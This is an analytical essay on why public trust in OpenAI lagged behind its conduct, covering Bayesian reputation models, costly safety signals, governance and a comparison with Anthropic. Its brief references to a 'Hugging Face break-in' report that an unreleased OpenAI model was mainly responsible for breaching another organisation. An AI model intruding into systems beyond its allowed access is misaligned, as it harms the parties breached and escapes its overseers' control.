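A reasonable person's belief can change slowly, as an invented example shows. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates about OpenAI. Ana, an official, is 90 percent sure that a laboratory is careful, or odds of 9 to 1. She thinks a careless laboratory is twice as likely as a careful one to have a public safety lapse, so each lapse she hears about halves the odds. After three lapses the odds are 9 to 8, and she still thinks the laboratory is probably careful. After a fourth they are 9 to 16, and she is only 36 percent sure.

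But Ana does not hear about every lapse. If only one in three becomes public, the laboratory will have had about twelve lapses by the time she hears of four. At two lapses a year, that takes six years, and the laboratory is careless the whole time.

Even this calculation has Ana changing her mind too quickly, because it ignores the quiet periods between lapses. Suppose a careless laboratory has two lapses a year, a careful one has one, and Ana knows that a third of them become public. Each month without bad news is then slight evidence that the laboratory is careful. If she counts those months, four public lapses in six years leave her about 81 percent sure that it is careful, not 36 percent. If public lapses continued at the same rate, she would need about 17 years in total to reach even odds. If every lapse became public, she would need less than six years.

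Ana's judgment is even worse if she doesn't know that the laboratory hides lapses. She would then expect about six public lapses in six years from a careful laboratory and twelve from a careless one. If she heard of only four, her confidence that this laboratory was careful would rise above 99 percent.

### An observer who expects change

Ana also assumes that a careful laboratory stays careful. Economists who want to explain lasting reputations often drop that assumption. Cripps and colleagues argued that a model of long-run reputation needs some way for doubt about a company's type to be "continually replenished". *Reputation-Driven Industry Dynamics* (Vial and Zurita, 2013) includes a small chance that another firm takes a company's place without customers noticing. Something similar can happen to a laboratory when its staff, board and investors change but it keeps its name.

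Ben also starts 90 percent sure that the laboratory is careful, but he thinks a careful laboratory has a 10 percent chance of becoming careless each year. Suppose he hears nothing about the laboratory for three years. His belief should fall to 81 percent after one year, 73 percent after two and about 66 percent after three. Ana, also without news, would still be 90 percent sure. The table shows what each of them would believe if several lapses then became public in quick succession.

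| Public lapses after three years without news | Ana's belief that the laboratory is careful | Ben's belief |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 percent | 66 percent |
| One | 82 percent | 49 percent |
| Two | 69 percent | 32 percent |
| Three | 53 percent | 19 percent |
| Four | 36 percent | 11 percent |

Ben doubts the laboratory after one lapse, while Ana doubts it only after four. They have the same evidence and agree about what a lapse means, so the difference comes entirely from her belief that a laboratory's character is fixed. That belief makes reputation lag behind conduct, and would do so even if the laboratory hid nothing.

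Under Ben's approach, a laboratory that stays careful will still lose his trust if he hears nothing from it. After ten years, he would be only 31 percent sure that it is careful. His 10 percent figure is a guess, and he ignores the chance that a careless laboratory improves. He is also too pessimistic if he has been following the news, because silence is then slight evidence that the laboratory is still careful. On Ana's assumptions about publicity, three quiet years would lower his belief to about 78 percent instead of 66. But he is right to want recent evidence from a company that asks for his trust.

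### Four causes of lag at OpenAI

Secrecy keeps outsiders from hearing about some problems. OpenAI's handling of the WilmerHale review after the board crisis is an example. In The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, an interview from April 2026, Farrow said he and his co-author had confirmed that the firm delivered its findings only in oral briefings. He contrasted this with its investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which produced hundreds of published pages. Altman told Farrow he believed everyone who later joined the board had received the briefing. A person with direct knowledge said this was false, though Farrow allowed that Altman might have been misinformed. Without a written report, even some directors may have had nothing to compare with the company's summary, though the lack of one does not mean that WilmerHale found anything worse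 than OpenAI disclosed.

*Censorship and Reputation* (Hauser, 2023) extends Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model to let a company pay to hide bad news. One of its real cases is a sugar industry group that paid three scientists $50,000 to play down research linking sugar to heart disease. In the model, if hiding bad news is cheap compared with improving the product, the company never invests in quality. If hiding it is somewhat more expensive, the company can do better by keeping quality high, so it has less to hide. Hauser also found that making concealment impossible can be worse than making it costly, because early bad news can leave a new company with no reputation worth protecting.

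Customers in Hauser's model know that a company can hide bad news, and they allow for it, so the model does not explain why people go on trusting a secretive company. Real people may be less suspicious. In a laboratory experiment by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, participants who could reveal or withhold information revealed good news and withheld bad news. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* concludes from the experiment that buyers may overestimate quality when sellers stay silent. Ana makes a similar mistake when she does not know that lapses are missing from the information she has.

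Legal limits on what employees and former employees can say keep the public from hearing from the people who know most about a company's conduct. OpenAI used such limits well before its exit agreements became public. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, reported in *OpenAI Under Fire* (2020) that OpenAI had kept some projects quiet by having employees sign non-disclosure agreements and forbidding them to talk to the press. Such limits can also hurt a company that has nothing to hide. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) models a market in which some firms can easily erase their records. Even a small fraction of these firms can wipe out what a firm gains by building a good reputation, because outsiders cannot tell whether a clean record has had anything erased from it.

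But people also kept quiet for reasons other than contracts. Farrow told The Verge that sources were "really, really leery" of being quoted when he began, and that many spoke openly by the end. He spent about eighteen months on the article, which appeared in April 2026, so he started after OpenAI had begun releasing former employees from their promises not to criticize it.

Founding documents prolong trust because they do not change when the company does. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, Hao argued that Altman made OpenAI a nonprofit partly because he could not match Google's money and needed another way to attract researchers and public goodwill. OpenAI's own explanation in 2015 was that a nonprofit could put everyone's benefit first. Either way, outsiders took the nonprofit structure as evidence of OpenAI's character. In February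 2020, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* described the Charter as having "a quasi-religious quality". The Charter was reasonable evidence about OpenAI's intentions in 2018, and belongs in the 90 percent that Ana starts with. But rereading the same pledges in 2023 would not have shown whether OpenAI could still keep them.

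Journalists need access to the companies they cover, which gives those companies some power over them. Hao told Democracy Now! that OpenAI refused to talk to her for three years after her 2020 profile. Other reporters could see that they might lose access if they wrote a critical article, but one case does not show that any of them softened their coverage. Hao later interviewed many OpenAI employees for her book, and Altman spoke to Farrow about a dozen times for an article that questioned his honesty. The need for access probably delayed bad news about OpenAI less than its employees' silence did.

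### Did officials know and have other priorities?

These models explain why beliefs change slowly, but much of the evidence about officials concerns what they did. An official who had stopped trusting OpenAI might have waited years to act because she had more urgent work or wanted American AI companies to grow. Reputation lag is a delay in belief, so that wait would not count as part of it. The gap of more than five years between the for-profit announcement and the senators' letter would then exaggerate how long officials were mistaken.

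Once officials learned of a problem, we would expect them to have acted soon if ignorance was the main cause, but to have done little if they had other priorities.

Federal policy in 2025 fits the second explanation well. The missing compute and the exit agreements were public by then, but in January Altman still stood beside President Trump to announce Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in AI infrastructure. Later that year, senators who backed a ban on state AI rules called for a "light-touch" approach. Hao told Democracy Now! (2025) that they were echoing Altman's recent testimony, though she had not reported on how the proposal came about. Democracy Now! also reported that Trump signed an executive order in December to bar states from enacting their own AI regulations.

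These decisions are hard to attribute to ignorance. Hao described a common Silicon Valley argument that, to stay ahead, the United States should restrict China's access to chips and leave its own AI companies unregulated. An official who accepted this could distrust OpenAI and still oppose new rules for it. Farrow also saw "so little political appetite for meaningful regulation".

Other officials acted soon after disclosures, as the senators did in 2024 and the state attorneys general did after the Hugging Face break-in. The timing could mean that they had just learned of the problems. But their quick responses would also make sense if they had distrusted OpenAI for years, because each disclosure created headlines and a political reason to act.

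OpenAI's announcement of its for-profit company in March 2019 is a better test, because it was public but caused no scandal. Members of the House intelligence committee did not ask about it when OpenAI's policy director testified three months later, and secrecy cannot be the reason. They may not have noticed the change, or may have assumed, as Ana would, that a careful laboratory would stay careful whatever its legal form. They may also have thought it irrelevant to a hearing about fake videos. The transcript does not show which explanation is right.

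The effect of earlier disclosure would probably have depended on the official and the fact disclosed. Officials could hardly have acted on the Superalignment team's compute shortage before insiders revealed it, and if they had learned of it sooner, the senators might have asked their questions months earlier. Earlier disclosure would probably have mattered much less to the White House in 2025, which embraced the AI industry when much of the bad news about OpenAI was already public.

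## Which signs of trustworthiness held up, and do they apply to other AI companies?

To act before a scandal, officials need evidence they can judge in advance, and much of what AI companies offer them is promises. A promise is better evidence if a careless company would lose a lot by making or breaking it. In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper for CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University. Toner was also an OpenAI director, and she and Altman quarreled over the paper a few weeks before the board dismissed him.

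### What makes a signal costly

The framework comes from political science, where scholars ask how a government can show that it is not bluffing. According to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, an article in that field, wars can result when nobody can send a credible signal. CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or financial price if it backs down. The paper describes four kinds:

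- Tying hands means making a public commitment, such as a promise to test AI models, so that the sender loses credibility by breaking it.
- Sunk costs are ones the sender accepts from the start, such as the cost of building a large testing facility.
- Installment costs fall due in the future, as when a developer agrees to let others keep verifying its systems.
- Reducible costs also come at the start, but the sender can recover some of them later, depending on what it does. Investment in AI models that people can interpret is an example.

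The general definition fits tied-hands signals best. A company that builds a testing facility has spent the money whether or not it keeps its word, but the spending is still informative if a company that didn't care about safety would have considered it a waste.

Suppose public trust is worth $100 million to an AI company. Delaying a model costs a careless company $150 million but a careful one only $60 million, because the careful one wanted some of the time for tests anyway. Only the careful company gains by delaying, so a delay is good evidence that a company is careful. If trust becomes worth $200 million, the careless company will delay too, and outsiders can no longer tell the two apart. A sacrifice that was good evidence when a company was small may therefore be weak evidence once it is large.

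Dewey Murdick of CSET told Axios (2023) that it is a problem when a company just says "Trust me" and gives up nothing by saying it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses "fakeability" for a similar idea, how easy it is to send a signal without doing what it implies. It also raises the problem that a signal's meaning can shift as people respond to perverse incentives.

### The comparison that angered Altman

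Imbrie, Daniels and Toner wrote mainly about governments, but one of their case studies compared OpenAI with Anthropic. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card describing the model's risks and how the company had tested it. Researchers received the card well, but Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought it had worked less well as a signal to everyone else, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. ChatGPT had alarmed large technology companies, and Google created a "green lane" to get products through its safety and ethics reviews faster.

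Anthropic, by contrast, had delayed its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable product. The authors counted the revenue it might have lost as an installment cost. They wrote that the delay showed Anthropic's willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to spur.

The comparison was reasonable, but it depended on Anthropic's account of its own motives. A company that was short of computing power or had nothing ready to sell would also have delayed a release. OpenAI had not set out to start a race either, since it expected ChatGPT to attract little notice.

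The New York Times reported that Altman told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded Toner. He thought her paper was dangerous to OpenAI while the FTC was investigating the company, and wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". Toner defended the paper as academic analysis. Her claim that Altman then lied to directors to get her off the board gained some support at the 2026 trial, where Tasha McCauley also testified that he had misled the board. In one incident, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, he misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed. Altman has denied trying to deceive the board.

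Altman had a legitimate complaint, since most companies would object if a director publicly praised a competitor during a federal investigation. But OpenAI had told the public that its directors served humanity ahead of the business. Tolerating Toner's criticism despite the harm to the company would have been credible evidence that OpenAI meant what it said.

### How OpenAI's own signals fared

The table applies the framework to six things that led people to trust OpenAI.

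| Signal | Kind of cost | Who could verify it | Who could enforce it | Cost of breaking it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge to assist a safer rival | Tying hands | Anyone could read it, but only insiders could judge whether it applied | Probably nobody, unless the board acted in bad faith | Embarrassment | Still in the Charter; no known use |
| Nonprofit control | Tying hands, with legal force | Attorneys general, using OpenAI's documents | Attorneys general | A lawsuit or a blocked restructuring | Survived in a narrower form |
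| Profit cap | Installment | OpenAI and its investors; most of the later caps were private | The nonprofit | Compensation for the nonprofit | Replaced by ordinary stock in 2025 |
| Withholding GPT-2 | Reducible | Anyone | Nobody | Some criticism | Lasted nine months, until OpenAI judged the risk low |
| 20 percent of computing power | Installment | Nobody outside OpenAI | Nobody | Nothing until staff left and spoke about it | Reportedly missed by a wide margin |
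| Altman's lack of equity | Installment, partly reducible | The public could learn of his direct holdings, but not easily of his other investments | Nobody outside OpenAI | Some loss of credibility | Weakened by his stakes in OpenAI's business partners |

Some of these labels are debatable. Withholding GPT-2 took staff time and drew ridicule, but publicity could offset part of that, so the cost was reducible. By holding no equity, Altman gave up more as OpenAI's value rose, but his investments in its business partners could offset some of that. His lack of equity also gave outsiders no information about his colleagues, some of whom held large stakes.

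Who controlled the payment mattered more than the kind of cost. The profit cap and the promise of computing power were both supposed to cost OpenAI something for years, but OpenAI's own leaders could reconsider them at any time. An installment cost, which a company pays over time, is convincing only after the company has paid it or if someone else can make the company pay.

OpenAI would dispute part of this record, because it renewed its computing promise in broader terms in 2024 and gave the nonprofit a large stake in exchange for removing the profit cap.

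The pledge to assist a rival is the hardest of the six to judge, because OpenAI has had no clear occasion to keep or break it. In November 2025, the 80,000 Hours podcast described it as still binding, though its legal force is doubtful.

### What charity law preserved

Nonprofit control held up better than the voluntary promises because officials outside OpenAI could enforce it. OpenAI's leaders were ready to give it up in December 2024, but they needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to the new structure. The attorneys general used that leverage to keep the nonprofit in control.

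Tyler Whitmer, the lawyer who campaigned against the original plan, discussed the result on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The attorneys general had hired their own financial advisers to check that the nonprofit was getting a fair deal. It received 26 percent of the company, up from the roughly 10 to 20 percent originally proposed. Whitmer thought public pressure had encouraged the officials to challenge a very well-funded opponent. As a campaigner, he has a motive to think so, but the timing fits, because OpenAI changed its plan within weeks of the campaigners' open letter.

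The settlement may also have given shareholders a way to enforce the safety rules. Shareholders who together held at least 2 percent of the company could sue on its behalf if directors put profit ahead of safety. A 2 percent stake was worth about $10 billion at the October 2025 valuation, so few outside the largest investors could have brought such a case.

Charity law protected only some of OpenAI's original commitments. OpenAI's original structure implied that the nonprofit alone would govern AGI, and Whitmer called the end of that arrangement a "poignant loss". A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights, but the two companies could renegotiate it. The attorneys general also had unusual leverage in 2025 because OpenAI wanted something from them. They had no similar opportunity in 2023 to ask how much computing power the Superalignment team was getting.

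### Who treats OpenAI as a precedent?

Toner and McCauley (2024), two of the directors who dismissed Altman, were among the first to draw general lessons from the case. They wrote in The Economist that they had joined the board hoping OpenAI's approach could be a blueprint for others, but had since concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that governments had to regulate AI. Losing a fight with OpenAI's management may have influenced their view, but they had also seen the structure from inside.

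Legal scholars with no part in that fight reached similar conclusions. Tallarita (2024) argued in ProMarket that Musk's lawsuit showed how hard it is to make a company's commitment to a social purpose enforceable. He warned that relying on AI companies to regulate themselves could be a "fatal mistake". Fan and Nguyen compared OpenAI with Anthropic and Musk's xAI, and questioned whether their structures could last while the companies raced one another. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* concludes more bluntly that corporate governance tools "have failed, and will continue to fail" at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic.

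Anthropic's stock market debut on November 19, 2026 renewed comparisons with OpenAI. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, published that day, Stokel-Walker (2026) used OpenAI's board crisis to ask who could overrule Anthropic's leaders. Lévesque (2026) extended the comparison to Google in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute. She found that all three companies claim to serve humanity but choose "financial interest" whenever the two conflict.

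The argument for generalizing is that OpenAI weakened its promises when it needed money, chips and staff, and its rivals need the same things. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026 despite $33.2 billion in revenue, according to a filing that Lévesque cites. The rivals also make the same kinds of promise and, like OpenAI, rely heavily on their own directors and executives to keep them. So they will probably weaken their promises as well.

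The Harvard Law Review piece gives a reason to expect this even where investors have little power. It suggests that the greatest threat to a private AI company's mission may come from the people and businesses around it rather than from traditional shareholders. The events of November 2023 fit this account. OpenAI's investors had no vote on Altman's dismissal, but its staff and Microsoft could still make it unworkable. Employees at other laboratories have similar skills and could find other jobs about as easily.

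But Lévesque's conclusion is too sweeping. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has delayed at least two models, and the company paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in. Those decisions slowed OpenAI in a close race, so it does not put money first in every conflict.

### One company is a small sample

*Public Benefit and Private Profit* (2025), a law article on OpenAI's restructuring, warns that the company's experience "can only help us know what we don't know". A simple calculation supports this caution. Suppose an official doesn't know how often companies like OpenAI abandon their safety promises and considers every rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. After seeing one company do it, she should raise her expected rate from 50 percent to about 67 percent. That is a real change, but it still leaves about a one-in-three chance that the next company will keep its promises.

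OpenAI's six signals are weaker evidence than six separate cases would be, because much the same group of people made them under the same pressures. People also study OpenAI partly because things went wrong there, and a company that kept its promises would attract fewer law articles.

### Is Anthropic different?

Anthropic is the most important test, because former OpenAI employees founded it and it has a strong reputation for safety. In *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, Willison quotes a New York Times report that a senior scientist and other researchers asked OpenAI's directors to push Altman out, failed, and left to form Anthropic. The report relied on three people familiar with the attempt.

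Anthropic has a different legal form, a public benefit corporation, and an independent Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of its directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported in October 2026 that the company's seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on other shareholder matters.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The Foundation appoints all of them | The trust elects four of seven; the founders can elect the other three |
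| Do the overseers run the company too? | Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board | None of the four trustees sits on the company's board |
| Overseers' financial interest | The Foundation owns a large stake | The trustees are supposed to have none |
| State supervision of a charity | Two attorneys general | None, because no charity controls the company |
| Power to halt a release | The Safety and Security Committee has it | Not clear from the company's prospectus |

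Anthropic's trustees are better separated from the business than OpenAI's Foundation is, and they have less to gain from a higher share price. But Anthropic has no outside official with the power to supervise it as a charity, which was the protection that worked best at OpenAI. It is therefore less clear who could make Anthropic's trustees do their job if they stopped doing it.

The trust is also hard to examine. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) pointed out in early October that the trust's governing agreement was not public, and presumed, but could not confirm, that a large majority of shareholders could dissolve the trust. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the design was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" who serve as trustees. Anthropic's founders helped choose the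 first trustees.

The founders' 50.1 percent protects them from impatient shareholders, but shareholders' votes did not bring Altman back. Anthropic has an unusual rule that is relevant to a staff revolt. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, explains that the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for one of its four seats and let employees vote on it. The same applies if the trust removes that director without cause. The rule gives staff a say before a dispute turns into a threat to resign. It could also weaken the trust, because employees may own shares and because, as KSL reported, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the nominating committee.

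It is too early to say whether Anthropic's founders learned the right lesson from OpenAI. They gave the company a different structure, but nobody outside it has seen its Long-Term Benefit Trust overrule management on an expensive decision. Until that happens, Anthropic's structure, like OpenAI's in 2019, is better evidence of its founders' intentions than of what the company will do under pressure.

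### The cost of trusting nobody

Public benefit corporation status guarantees little by itself, but companies can add stronger terms to it, as OpenAI had to in 2025. Some critics have concluded that such legal forms are mostly for show. Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* calls AI companies' use of the public benefit corporation "a wildly successful form of ethics-washing". An observer who dismisses every such company will miss the differences in their terms.

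Blanket distrust could also make companies less careful. In the earlier example, the careful company spent $60 million on a delay because the delay earned it trust worth $100 million. If outsiders have decided that no AI company deserves trust, the delay earns none. Managers who care about safety may still choose it, but they will have more trouble defending it to investors.

Regulation would solve part of this problem, because a company has to meet a legal minimum whether or not anyone admires it for that. But companies would still make many decisions that no law covers, and officials would have to judge those decisions. CSET's paper concluded that signals are sometimes "noisy" but "still necessary".

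Officials can also depend less on companies by talking to more people, which would help even if every company were honest. Karen Hao told Hendrix in November 2023 that every government group consulted the AI companies and then compiled its own list of other people to talk to, which amplified what the companies said.

### Questions to ask about a safety promise

OpenAI's history cannot tell an official whether to believe another company, but it does suggest what to ask.

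- How much has the company promised, by when, and who will measure it? OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power without publishing the total or a schedule, so outsiders could not tell that it was falling behind.
- Who decides whether the promise applies? OpenAI's own board would have judged whether a rival was careful enough to deserve its help.
- Can the people who would profit from changing the promise agree to change it? OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote the contract that had kept AGI out of Microsoft's hands.
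- Who outside the company can enforce it, and where do they get their information? Attorneys general rescued nonprofit control, but they relied on OpenAI's own documents. Companies are "not required to make very much public", as Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker.
- Could the overseers act if the staff and the main supplier of computing power opposed them? OpenAI's directors had every legal right to dismiss Altman and could not make it last.
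- Are employees free to say that the company has broken its word? For years, OpenAI's exit agreements made silence look like satisfaction.
- What else do the leaders own? Altman told the Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI, but he had invested in companies that stood to do business with it.
- Does the promise cover models that the company has not released? The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was one that OpenAI never meant to sell.
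- What has the company given up recently, at its present size? Withholding GPT-2 cost OpenAI no sales, so it was poor evidence of how the company would treat a profitable product.
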